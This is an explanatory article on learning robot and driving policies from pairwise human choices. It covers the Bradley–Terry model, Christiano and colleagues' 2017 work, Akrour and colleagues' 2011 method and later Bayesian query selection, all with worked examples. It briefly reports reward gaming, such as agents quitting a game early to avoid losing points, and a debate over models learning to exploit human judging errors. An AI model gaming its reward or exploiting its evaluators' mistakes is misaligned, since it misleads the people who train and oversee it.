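# Learning policies for new tasks from pairwise human choices

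## What it means to learn a policy from pairwise choices

Learning from pairwise choices is a way to teach a machine how to behave when nobody has written down what good behaviour is. A person sees two examples of behaviour and picks the better one. The machine adjusts, and the person sees two more. Researchers mostly classify this as preference-based reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two groups introduced that field independently in 2011.

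### Environment, policy and task

An environment consists of states, actions and transitions. In a driving simulator, a state records the position and speed of every car, an action is turning the wheel or pressing a pedal, and the transitions give the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, the record of the states visited and the actions taken.

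A reward is a number attached to each step, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

G = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H)

where s and a are the state and action at each of H steps. Other drivers brake and change lanes unpredictably, so the same policy earns different returns on different runs. The usual yardstick for a policy is therefore its expected return, the average over runs. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) has a small example in which only three trajectories can follow from a certain state, with returns of 5, 10 and −5. One policy averages 0.5 from there and another averages 7.5, purely because they produce the three trajectories with different frequencies.

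In a new task, the environment stays the same but the reward changes, and the machine does not know the new reward. For example, the roads and the car are the same as before, but this passenger wants a smooth ride, whereas the last passenger wanted a fast one. The machine can drive any number of simulated miles, but it has no way to score them.

### The loop

In general, the machine proposes a pair of candidate behaviours, called a query, and a chooser, either a person or a program simulating one, picks the better of the two. The machine then updates an internal representation, which may describe behaviours, the task, or the chooser's utility (a hidden score assumed to explain the answers). It uses the updated representation to propose another pair, and repeats the process until the budget of queries runs out, when it recommends a policy.

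Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran this loop as three parallel processes. The first trained a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning against an estimated reward. The second took pairs of short trajectory segments from the policy's runs and sent them to the chooser. The third refitted the reward estimate to all the answers so far. The choosers were contractors who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and watched clips one to two seconds long. They took three to five seconds per answer on average. As a check, the researchers repeated the experiments with a program that always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. They collected 700 human answers for each simulated robotics task. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious reward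 function.

The best-known method to come out of this work is training language models with a reward model. People compare two responses to the same prompt, engineers fit a reward model to their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score well on it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) both describe this process. The statistics are the same, but many of these methods treat a whole response as a single action, whereas a policy in an environment acts over many steps, with random events between them.

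### Why choices, and what they cost

The alternative is to write the reward by hand. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where it is hard to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensors. They point out that a rough version tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Kaufmann and colleagues collect examples of this, including agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

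Another alternative is to demonstrate the task. This requires someone who can do it, so it cannot be used for many robots with unfamiliar bodies, and a machine that imitates its teacher will struggle to outperform them. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. For example, a person who drives aggressively may want to be driven gently. Comparing two rides requires only the ability to recognise the better one, not programming or driving skill. People can still misjudge which is better, and Kaufmann and colleagues report an ongoing debate over whether machines trained this way learn to exploit such errors.

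Pairwise choices are easy to make, but each one provides little information. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes that each answer carries at most one bit, which is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both outcomes are equally likely. Identifying one policy among a thousand candidates therefore takes at least ten answers, even if the person never errs and every query splits the remaining candidates exactly in half. Answers also tend to become less informative as learning proceeds, because the machine can predict more of them in advance. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the machine receives a number at every step.

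### The Bradley–Terry model

Choosers make mistakes, and to learn from their answers the machine needs an assumption about when. Nearly all the work in this field starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing option a over option b depends only on the difference in their utilities, u(a) − u(b):

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b)))

If the two options are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The better option's chance rises to 55% when the difference is 0.2, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3.

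Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a simple model of the chooser. Each option has a true utility, but the chooser perceives that utility plus a random error and picks the option with the larger perceived value. So the chooser picks a when its lead in true utility is larger than the other option's error minus its own. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, then the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula. The size of the errors sets the unit of utility. When the gap in utility is 1, the chooser picks the worse option 27% of the time.

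Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to maximising the sum of log P over all the choices. Liu and colleagues note that when utility is a weighted sum of features, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two options' features. They also note that only differences in utility can be recovered from the data, because adding the same constant to every utility changes no probability.

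Because choosers make errors, an answer can provide far less than the one-bit maximum. Suppose the size of the gap between two options is known, but each is equally likely to be the better one. An answer from a chooser who is right 73% of the time provides about 0.16 bits. At 55%, it provides only about 0.007 bits, so close calls take many answers to settle.

People depart from the model in several ways, and Christiano and colleagues corrected for one of them. They assumed that the chooser answers at random on 10% of queries, which changes the predicted probability of a choice from P to 0.05 + 0.9P. The predicted probability of choosing the better option therefore never exceeds 95%, even when it is much better, which allows for mistakes such as a tired contractor pressing the wrong key.

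### Policies, trajectories and segments

What exactly does the chooser compare? The question sounds like a detail, but the answer can decide which policy wins.

Comparing two policies means judging how each behaves in general, over all the runs it might produce. Comparing two trajectories means judging one run of each. Comparing two segments means judging a few moments. (Some methods ask about two actions in one state, or about two states, but *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes trajectory comparisons as the most common kind, and choices between actions as demanding, since the expert has to foresee where each action leads.)

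Short segments take people less effort to compare than whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that showed whole trajectories, for less than ten times the human effort. Segments remain in use: *UBP2* (2026) compares them under the Bradley–Terry model with a limited number of queries. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) argues that people cannot compare distributions over endless trajectories because they contain too much data to process. But a segment ends partway through a trajectory, and a chooser may well take into account what seems about to happen next.

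A small example shows how much the unit of comparison matters. Policy A always returns 3. Policy B returns 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, so its expected return is 4 and it is the better policy. Suppose a chooser sees one run of each policy per query and almost never misjudges a return. The chooser will pick B in the roughly 40% of queries where B returns 10, and A in the rest. Over a thousand queries A wins about 600, and a machine that counts wins will recommend the worse policy with more confidence as queries accumulate.

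Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, give a more lopsided case: a policy that returns 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0 loses 90% of comparisons to a policy that always returns 0.01, though its mean is ten times higher. They also prove that pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. For instance, a cycle appears if the earlier example of policies A and B gains a policy C that returns 4 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 64%, and C beats A in 60%, though C has the lowest mean of the three, at 2. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) attributes the problem to a similarity with majority voting, where such cycles are a long-standing problem.

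### How a fitted utility can still find B

Counting wins gives each policy a score. Fitting a utility instead gives a score to each trajectory, or to each step within it, and the machine then computes each policy's average. The example has three kinds of run to score: A's steady run, B's good run and B's bad run. The machine can learn how often B's good run occurs by running B, without asking the chooser. If the fitted scores are 3, 10 and 0, B averages 4 against A's 3, so the machine picks B.

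This works only if the gaps between the scores, and not just their order, are about right. The scores 3, 4 and 0 put the three runs in the same order, but with them B averages 1.6 and A wins. A chooser who never errs reveals only the order of these three runs, no matter how many times they compare them.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry choices between trajectories leave less doubt about the reward than errorless choices do, because the error rate shows how far apart two options are. Suppose one point of return is worth a tenth of a unit of utility to a chooser, who therefore prefers A's run to B's bad run 57% of the time and B's good run to A's run 67% of the time. Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula turns these percentages into utility gaps of 0.3 and 0.7, the same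 ratio as the true gaps in return, 3 and 7. B then averages 0.4 and A 0.3, measured from B's bad run. This chooser errs so often that B also narrowly wins a plain count of choices, with 52%.

The same method needs a lot of data when the chooser rarely makes mistakes. If one point of return is a full unit of utility, the chooser wrongly rejects B's good run about once in 1,100 comparisons. Fifty answers will probably include no such mistake, in which case the fitted gap depends on the designer's initial assumptions. Skalse and colleagues state that their result needs unlimited data and errors of exactly the assumed form.

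Choices can also reveal the size of rewards without relying on mistakes, because rewards add up over a trajectory. If a chooser prefers one good run of B to three runs of A in a row, the good run must be worth more to them than the three runs of A combined. Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments even errorless choices between segments determine the reward up to its scale, while in others they determine little beyond the order of single steps.

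### Comparing policies directly

Showing the chooser more runs also helps, but it takes more viewing time. If each query shows five runs of A and five of B, a chooser who correctly judges the totals picks B 66% of the time. With twenty-five runs of each, this rises to 85%. In the limit, the chooser is comparing the policies themselves. Skalse and colleagues prove that errorless choices between distributions of trajectories, ranked by expected return, determine the reward precisely enough to rank every policy in that environment. A person might also watch all fifty runs and still prefer the steady 3, which need not be a mistake. A 10 may be worth less than 7.5 to that person, on a scale where a 3 is worth 3 and a 0 is worth nothing, and then A is the better policy for them.

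Researchers had used comparisons of policies before, as Xu and colleagues mention, but *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) was the first paper to define them as a formal type of feedback alongside trajectory comparisons. In its example, an expert watches recordings of two drivers and judges who drives better overall, rather than on any one trip. In the strict version of the definition, the answer means that the preferred policy's expected return is at least as high as the other's. In the Bradley–Terry version, expected returns replace utilities in the formula, so B, whose expected return is 1 higher than A's, would win 73% of the time instead of 40%.

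Lazzati and Metelli also measured how much uncertainty remains after a small amount of feedback. They used a program called Alice as the chooser, with hidden values for three kinds of object on a three-lane road. Alice provided one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons, all without error. The researchers then estimated how much better always steering right was than always steering left, by Alice's values. The true difference in expected return was 0.39, but the feedback was compatible with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so it did not even show which policy was better.

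## Preference-based policy learning: the 2011 method step by step

One of the two groups that introduced the field in 2011 built a complete version of the loop, simple enough to follow by hand. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, had swarm robots in mind, which are small, cheap robots that work together in large numbers. A person can judge whether a swarm is exploring a building well, but can hardly write a reward for a single robot, or demonstrate its part, when the goal concerns the swarm as a whole. Simulators are of limited use too, because their cost grows faster than the size of the swarm and no two robots leave the factory quite alike. (The other group, which Kaufmann and colleagues identify as Cheng and colleagues, learned from rankings of the actions available in a state.)

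The method repeats four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a policy by running it for a fixed number of steps.
2. The chooser ranks the new run against the earlier ones.
3. A program on the robot fits a score, called the return estimate, to all the rankings so far.
4. The robot tries out new policies on its own, grades them with the help of the return estimate, and picks one to demonstrate next.

The 2011 paper describes ranking policies, but the chooser sees only one run of each, so the choice is between trajectories. The goal was to reach a good policy with between a few dozen and a couple of hundred demonstrations.

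### Describing a policy by what it does

In the experiments, a policy was a small neural network whose 121 weights determined how it turned the readings of eight infrared sensors into commands to two motors. Networks with almost identical weights can behave very differently. *APRIL*, a follow-up paper (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), gives the example of a robot in front of an obstacle, where a slight tendency to turn right or left can affect everything it does afterwards. Because the chooser reacts only to the behaviour, the obvious score, a function of the weights, would have to jump unpredictably, and a few dozen rankings are far too few to learn such a function.

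A score could also use measurements that matter to the task, such as the distance to a target, but a robot without a simulator has no access to them. The robot does have its own log, which records all its sensor and motor values at every step. The program compresses this log into a behavioural representation, a vector that describes the policy by what it does.

To do this, it goes through the log and keeps a list of clusters, each with a reading at its centre. Two readings count as close if no sensor or motor value differs by more than a tolerance ε. A reading that is close to none of the existing centres becomes the centre of a new cluster. The list carries over from one policy to the next. The representation of a policy is then a histogram with one entry per cluster:

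μ[i] = (number of steps whose reading lies within ε of centre i) / H

where H is the number of steps in the run.

Suppose a robot has one sensor, which reads 0 in the open and 1 against a wall, and one motor, which runs at a speed between 0 and 1. In this made-up example, ε is 0.3 and each run lasts ten steps. Policy P drives fast across open floor for six steps, with readings around (0.1, 0.9), and then slowly along a wall for four, with readings around (0.8, 0.2). This creates two clusters and the histogram (0.6, 0.4). Policy Q drives fast across open floor for three steps and slowly along the wall for seven, so its histogram is (0.3, 0.7). Policy R drives fast across open floor for five steps, slowly along the wall for one, and then fast along the wall for four, with readings around (0.8, 0.9). These last readings differ from the first cluster's centre by 0.7 in the sensor value and from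 the second's by 0.7 in the motor value, both more than ε, so they form a third cluster. R's histogram is (0.5, 0.1, 0.4).

P and Q never drove fast beside a wall, so appending a zero updates their histograms to (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.3, 0.7, 0). The robot does not have to rerun the old policies, and the old rankings remain usable. In other cases the zero can be slightly wrong, because an old reading may also lie within ε of the new centre, and the program does not go back to count it.

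The histogram also discards the order of events, so a policy that creeps along the wall and then crosses the floor has the same histogram as P.

### From rankings to weights

The return estimate is a weighted sum of the histogram's entries:

J(μ) = w[1] μ[1] + w[2] μ[2] + … + w[n] μ[n]

To find the weights, the program solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to J(μᵢ) − J(μⱼ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0, for every pair in which the chooser ranked run i above run j

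Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Each constraint requires the better run to lead by at least 1, and ξᵢⱼ is the amount by which the lead falls short of 1. The constant C sets the penalty for falling short relative to the penalty for large weights. A full ranking of t runs produces t(t − 1)/2 constraints. This method is called the ranking support vector machine, and Joachims had used it in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* to learn to order search results from users' clicks.

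The ranking problem serves the same purpose as fitting a Bradley–Terry model, but it treats mistakes differently. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists both among the losses in use. In the ranking problem, a pair adds no loss if the preferred run's score leads by at least 1, and the loss rises linearly as the lead falls below 1. Allowing these shortfalls lets the method tolerate contradictory answers, but it does not model how often the chooser errs, so it cannot use the error rate to infer how much better one run is than another. The gaps between scores depend instead on the required lead of 1 and the penalty on large weights.

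Suppose the chooser has ranked P above Q. If C is large enough to enforce the full lead, fast driving in the open gets a weight of 1.67 and creeping along the wall gets −1.67, so P scores 0.33 and Q scores −0.67. (With C = 1, the value Akrour and colleagues used, the weights would be 0.3 and −0.3, and P would lead by only 0.18.) R, which the chooser has not yet seen, scores 0.67 because it hardly creeps at all. Its four steps of fast driving along the wall add nothing to its score, because no answer so far involves that cluster and so its weight is 0. If the chooser then ranks R above P, the weights become 1.11 for fast driving in the open, −2.22 for creeping along the wall and 1.11 for fast driving along the wall.

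A weight reflects how strongly time spent in a cluster has correlated with better rankings among the policies the chooser has seen. Akrour and colleagues contrast this with the value of a state in ordinary reinforcement learning, which estimates the highest return obtainable from that state and can only rise as the machine discovers better policies. A weight can also fall. In the example, the weight on fast driving in the open drops from 1.67 to 1.11 after the chooser sees R, although the open floor is as useful as before.

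Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag later saw this happen with a real robot in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*. An e-puck, a small wheeled robot, had to drive up to another robot, and a person compared its runs of 80 steps. The weights of some positions between the start and the goal rose over the first few answers and then fell. Early on, reaching a halfway position sets a run apart from the others. Once several runs reach the goal, a run that spends longer at a halfway position has less time left to spend at the goal.

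### Proposing the next policy

The return estimate lets the robot grade any policy it has run without asking the chooser. But the estimate takes a histogram as its input, and no formula gives the network weights that would produce a desirable histogram. The robot therefore searches by trial and error, using an evolution strategy. It makes seven variants of the current best policy by adding random numbers to the network weights, then runs each variant and computes its histogram. A variant that does better than the current policy replaces it. The random changes become larger after an improvement, by a factor of 1.5 in their variance, and about 10% smaller after a round without one. In the maze experiment, the robot went through ten rounds before each demonstration, so it made 70 runs for every one that the chooser saw.

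If the robot graded the variants by J alone, the search would tend to stay with familiar behaviour, because a cluster that no demonstrated policy has visited has a weight of 0. The criterion therefore has a second term:

F(μ) = J(μ) + α E(μ)

E(μ) measures how much the candidate differs from the most similar policy already demonstrated. To compare two policies, the program counts the clusters that only the one visits (a), those that only the other visits (b), and those that both visit (c), and computes

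Δ = (a + b − c) / (√(a + c) · √(b + c))

P and Q visit the same two clusters, so their Δ is −1, the lowest possible value, even though they divide their time differently. R visits both of P's clusters and one more, so the Δ between P and R is −0.41. Two policies with no cluster in common have a Δ of at least 2.

The weight α on this term changes with the results. When a new policy beats all the earlier ones, the program multiplies α by a constant greater than 1. After a failure it reduces α by a smaller factor, chosen so that a fixed number of failures cancels one success. For example, if a success doubles α and a failure cuts it by 16%, four failures undo one success. The program therefore explores more after successes. The idea comes from evolution strategies, which lengthen their steps as long as the steps keep succeeding. After a run of failures, α is small and the choice of the next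 policy depends mostly on the return estimate.

The loop also needs two policies to start from. Random networks mostly behave in uninteresting ways that are hard to rank, so the robot generates a set of them and picks the one that spreads its time most evenly over many clusters. The second policy is the one in the set with the largest Δ from the first. In the maze and two-robot experiments, though, starting from random policies gave much the same results after the first few demonstrations.

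### The experiments

Akrour and colleagues ran three experiments in simulation, repeating each 41 times and averaging the results. The chooser was always a program that had access to how well each run had gone, compared whole trajectories and made no mistakes. They also tested two simpler searches for comparison. The first, which they call Expert-Only, had no return estimate, so the evolution strategy relied on the chooser's raw preferences. The second, novelty search, ignored the choices and always demonstrated the candidate that differed most from its nearest predecessors.

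In the maze, the robot had to reach a target zone at the far end within 2,000 steps, about twice as many as a robot that knew the way would need. The chooser preferred the run that came closer to the zone or reached it sooner, and declared a tie if the difference was less than 50 units of distance or 50 steps. The sensors had a range of 6 cm, so all places away from the walls looked alike to the robot. With ε at 0.45, the readings formed fewer than 1,000 clusters. The robot first reached the zone after an average of 39 demonstrated policies, compared with 140 with Expert-Only. The authors attribute the difference to the return estimate, which filtered out unpromising policies before the chooser saw them.

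These figures count demonstrations, not pairwise choices. A chooser who places each new run in a full ranking by answering one pair at a time, halving the remaining positions with each answer, could need up to 171 answers to rank 39 runs, or fewer if there are ties. Expert-Only requires comparing each new run only with the best so far, which takes 139 answers. The method clearly reduces the number of runs a person has to watch, but with a full ranking it might not reduce the number of questions. *APRIL* describes the chooser as comparing each new run only with the previous best, in which case 39 runs take 38 answers.

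The saving also requires more robot time. The robot made about 2,600 runs that nobody watched between the two initial policies and the 39th demonstration. That is easy in a simulator, but the method was meant to work without one. Wirth and colleagues note that searching directly over policy parameters often takes so many runs that researchers assume a simulator is available.

The authors also used the maze to test the behavioural representation. With the diversity term switched off, they fitted one return estimate to the histograms and another to the 121 network weights. The weight-based version learned almost nothing and did no better than Expert-Only.

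In the two-robot experiment, both robots followed the same policy and had to explore an arena while staying near each other. The chooser counted the floor tiles that either robot visited while the two were less than 100 units apart. Most policies let the robots wander off separately, so useful behaviour was rare. Here the method needed about a tenth as many demonstrations as Expert-Only. The robots started from random positions, so a policy could win a comparison because its two robots happened to start close together. The histogram also depends on the starting position, and the authors suggest leaving out the first part of each run to reduce this effect.

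Novelty search won only on the smallest problem, a four-by-four grid in which the robot had to reach the opposite corner and stay there. The grid is a two-dimensional version of a toy problem for which the authors prove convergence. Its roughly 4.3 billion policies produce only 6,334 distinguishable histograms, so trying out different behaviours soon leads to the right one. Novelty search found its first optimal policy at about the 20th demonstration, and preference-based policy learning at about the 30th. But because novelty search makes no use of what it finds, it produced only two optimal policies in the first 100 demonstrations, while the preference-based method produced about 25. Novelty search did worse than Expert-Only in the maze, where a robot can behave differently in far more ways without getting closer to the target, and slightly worse with two robots.

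The simulated chooser never made mistakes, so these results do not show how the method performs when a person does. In later work on real robots, Akrour and colleagues found that they could not ignore errors in the answers, and moved to a Bayesian version that models those errors.

### Too many clusters, and fragments of a run

The tolerance ε determines how finely the histogram distinguishes one situation from another. A large ε groups together situations whose differences matter to the task, while a small ε creates more clusters, and so more weights to fit to the same few dozen rankings. Halving ε can double the number of clusters for every independent dimension in which the readings vary, which is a factor of 8 for three dimensions and 1,024 if all ten sensor and motor values vary freely. Akrour and colleagues consider this exponential growth the main limitation of their approach.

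A policy can be described by what it does without using clusters. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) feeds each state and action into a fixed set of random cosine functions and averages the results over a policy's runs, with more weight on early steps. The distance between two policies' averages approximates a standard measure of how differently they distribute their time over states and actions. The error bound suggests that the number of functions needs to grow only in proportion to the number of state and action values. However, the paper used the averages to collect varied policies for simulated control tasks with a known reward, so its results do not show whether a few dozen choices would be enough to fit a score to these descriptions.

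The other limitation is that the histogram covers a whole run, while a person may, as Akrour and colleagues suggest, like or dislike only a fragment of it. Suppose a chooser rejects a run because the robot scrapes along a table leg for 20 of its 2,000 steps. The scraping accounts for 0.01 of the histogram. In the ranking problem, the most that one pair can contribute to any weight is C times the difference between the two runs in that cluster. With C = 1, this answer contributes at most 0.01 to the weight of the scraping cluster. If the rejected run also spent 30 percentage points more of its time on open floor than the other run, which the chooser did not mind, the same answer counts thirty times as strongly against open floor. Only further comparisons in which open floor and scraping do not go together can correct this.

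Comparing shorter segments reduces the problem but does not remove it. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAWS* that a choice between two segments constrains only the sum of the step scores in each, so many ways of dividing credit among the steps fit the same choices equally well. Most methods nevertheless use the individual step scores to improve the policy. Taranovic and colleagues instead score whole segments and train the policy to imitate the recorded segments, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Their method outperformed earlier ones on simulated manipulation and locomotion tasks, with a program choosing between the segments. However, the training weights every step within a segment equally, including any that had nothing to do with the choice.

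## Updating a belief about the task and choosing the next pair

Many different sets of weights usually fit the same few dozen answers. The 2011 method kept only one, so it had no measure of how uncertain the weights remained. The Bayesian version of the loop keeps every candidate set and gives each a probability, and these probabilities together are the machine's belief. The features that describe behaviour stay fixed, and each answer moves probability from the candidates that predicted it badly to those that predicted it well.

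### One update

Suppose a passenger in the self-driving car may want speed, smoothness, or a balance of the two, and the machine starts with a probability of 1/3 for each. It shows two rides, and the passenger picks the faster one. A passenger who wants speed would do so with probability 0.9, one who wants balance with probability 0.5, and one who wants smoothness with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule multiplies each old probability by the probability of the observed answer, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

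| Task | Before | P(answer given task) | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.333 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.56 |
| Balance | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.31 |
| Smoothness | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.13 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.533 | 1 |

The products sum to 0.533, which is the probability the machine assigned to this answer before the passenger gave it. If the passenger sees the same pair again and picks the slower ride, the factors are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, and the belief becomes 0.18, 0.50 and 0.32. The belief can still recover from the contradiction because no candidate's probability had dropped to zero.

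Real systems have a continuum of candidates. These are usually all the weight vectors w of a certain length, and the utility of a trajectory is the weighted sum w·μ of its features μ. A program approximates the belief with a large random sample of these vectors and reweights the sample after each answer. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag used 50,000 vectors for a small robot in *Interactive Robot Education* (2013). In a longer simulated experiment, they used 10,000 and drew a new sample whenever a few vectors held most of the probability.

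### Beliefs over policies and beliefs over utilities

The candidates don't have to be utilities. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, put the belief on the parameters θ of the policy itself. Their chooser has a target policy in mind, sees two short segments that begin in the same state, and prefers the one that looks more like what the target policy would have done. The probability of preferring segment i to segment j is

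P(i over j) = Φ((d(j, θ) − d(i, θ)) / σ)

where d(i, θ) is the average distance, in states and actions, between segment i and the segments that policy θ produces from the same start. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which does the job of the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model, and σ sets how often the chooser errs. If the distances are 2 and 3 and σ is 1, the chooser picks the closer segment 84% of the time.

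Each sample from this kind of belief is a policy that the program can run immediately. Updating the belief takes the most computation. To check how well a candidate policy predicts an answer, the program has to run that policy many times from the query's start state, and Wilson and colleagues assume a good simulator for this. The belief also has as many dimensions as the policy has parameters, which was 100 in their largest problem. Because the chooser judges how closely a segment resembles the target policy's behavior, a segment that outperforms the target policy by behaving differently counts as worse.

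By contrast, updating a belief over utilities requires no new runs, because how well a weight vector predicts an answer depends only on w·(μᵢ − μⱼ), the difference in utility between two runs that the robot has already recorded. But to act on a weight vector drawn from the belief, the robot must solve a reinforcement learning problem to find the policy that maximises the corresponding utility, and it must do so again for each new vector it considers.

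### A chooser who errs

*APRIL*, the 2012 follow-up to the 2011 method, considered every weight vector that agrees with all the answers so far. Akrour and colleagues expected some answers to be wrong, but they reasoned that some vectors would still satisfy them all, because there were only a few dozen answers and the space had far more dimensions. Those vectors could still be the wrong ones, and by 2013 the group had a model of the mistakes in the answers.

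In this model, z = w·(μᵢ − μⱼ) is the true lead of run i over run j, and δ is a threshold. If the lead exceeds δ, the chooser always gets the answer right. Below δ, the probability of preferring run i is ½ + z/(2δ), so it falls in a straight line to 50% as the lead shrinks to zero. The machine does not know δ. It assumes that δ takes a fresh value for every answer, with all values between 0 and an upper limit M equally likely. Averaging over them gives

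P(i over j) = ½ + (z / 2M) · (1 + ln(M / |z|))

for leads smaller than M. A chooser then picks the better run 67% of the time when its lead is a tenth of M, and 92% of the time when it is half of M.

A single threshold for the whole session would be simpler, but one exceptionally bad mistake could then keep the machine from ever identifying an otherwise consistent chooser. Separate thresholds also allow for people who change their minds or take turns, but they slow learning from a reliable chooser. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this model gives a mistake zero probability once the lead exceeds M, so one mistake on such a pair permanently reduces the probability of the true weights to zero.

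Akrour and colleagues tested the model on the e-puck docking task, where the robot had 16 states and five actions and the researchers themselves compared whole runs. In all five sessions, the robot found a policy that reached its target within five answers. In one session, the person's third answer mistakenly favored a run that spent much less time at the target. The weight on having nothing in sight then rose above all the others and the robot's next policy went wrong, but it recovered after one more answer. This recovery is encouraging, but it followed a single mistake in a very small problem.

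In a simulated experiment from the same work, a robot had to reach a corner of a 25-cell grid, and a program that made errors according to the model compared runs of 300 steps. The researchers varied both the program's actual limit on its errors and the limit M that the learner assumed. Learning speed depended mainly on how reliable the program was, but an equally reliable program made more mistakes when the learner assumed a high M. A learner that assumes a high M changes its belief slowly, so it keeps showing mediocre runs that are hard to tell apart, which makes errors more likely. Because a program can't get bored or annoyed, the whole effect came from the choice of pairs, and it might be larger with people.

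### Pairs on which the candidates disagree

Wilson and colleagues tried two rules for picking the next pair. In query by disagreement, the program draws a start state and two policies from the belief, and shows the resulting segments if the policies behave differently enough from that state. In expected belief change, the program generates many such pairs and picks the one whose answer should shift the belief the most. The shift is the sum of the absolute changes in probability, averaged over the two possible answers. For the passenger's first query, the sum is 0.46 if the passenger chooses the faster ride and 0.52 if they choose the slower one, which averages to 0.49.

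The rules were tested on four standard simulated control problems: swinging a two-link robot into a handstand, getting an underpowered car out of a valley, balancing a pole on a cart, and keeping a bicycle upright. A program with a hand-designed target policy made the choices, and it erred in exactly the way the learner assumed. The segments were 10 to 20 steps long, except for the bicycle, where they were 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding.

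The learner found the target policy in all four problems, even when it picked pairs at random. But in the valley, it took more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen by expected belief change. Most policies drawn at random behave almost identically there, so most random pairs show little difference. Careful selection also helped a lot with the pole. For the handstand, 25 random queries were enough. For the bicycle, Wilson and colleagues had restricted the start states to nearly upright positions, where good and bad riding are easy to tell apart. Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement except on the bicycle, but took about ten times as long to compute.

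### Expected utility of selection

Both of these rules are designed to learn as much as possible about the target. A machine that only needs a good policy can do without much of this information, such as which of two terrible rides the passenger dislikes more.

*APRIL* therefore scores a new run by how good the better of the two runs on display is likely to be:

EUS(new) = E[max(w·μ_new, w·μ_best)]

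where μ_best describes the best run so far and the average E is over the belief. This is the expected utility of selection. Suppose the passenger's favourite so far is ride A, the belief is the one in the table above, and the machine could show either ride B or ride C next:

| Ride | Utility for speed (0.56) | Utility for balance (0.31) | Utility for smoothness (0.13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, best so far | 3 | 2 | 0 |
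| B, faster | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| C, gentle | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Ride A has an expected utility of 2.31, B has 2.19 and C has 1.13. Showing B alongside A raises the expected utility of the better ride to 2.88, because the passenger can choose B if they want speed and keep A otherwise. Showing C alongside A raises it to 2.81.

The same reasoning makes the 2011 method's separate diversity term unnecessary. Under a belief, a kind of behaviour that no run has shown yet can have a positive or negative weight instead of zero. Suppose its weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the best run so far has a utility of 0. A run consisting only of the new behaviour has an expected utility of 0 but an expected utility of selection of 0.5.

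Averaging over all consistent weights was too expensive in spaces with many dimensions, so Akrour and colleagues replaced the average with two solutions of the ranking problem from the 2011 method. They solved it once with the added answer "new beats best", which gives weights w⁺ and a minimised objective F⁺, and once with the opposite answer, which gives w⁻ and F⁻. The approximate score is

w⁺·μ_new / F⁺ + w⁻·μ_best / F⁻

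A large objective F means that the added answer is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, so 1/F serves as a rough substitute for that answer's probability. On artificial problems with 10 to 100 dimensions, this shortcut did about as well as averaging over 10,000 sampled vectors, though it got worse as the number of dimensions increased.

They then compared *APRIL* with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. One test was the car in the valley. In the other, a policy set the monthly drug dose for a simulated cancer patient, and the chooser, again a program, preferred the treatment with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months. The program compared whole trajectories and made no mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning was faster, taking two rounds with the patient and seven with the car, but it started from an expert trajectory.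 *APRIL* reached the same performance in both tests after about 15 yes-or-no answers.

### Programming by Feedback

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) combined this selection rule with the model of a chooser who makes errors. The rule counts only the two runs shown, but after the answer the machine could find a policy better than either. The ideal measure, expected posterior utility, counts the best policy available after each possible answer, but computing it requires solving two reinforcement learning problems for every candidate pair. Viappiani and Boutilier had shown that the best pair scores the same on both measures when the chooser makes no errors. Akrour and colleagues proved that under their error model the two best scores differ by at most about M/20.

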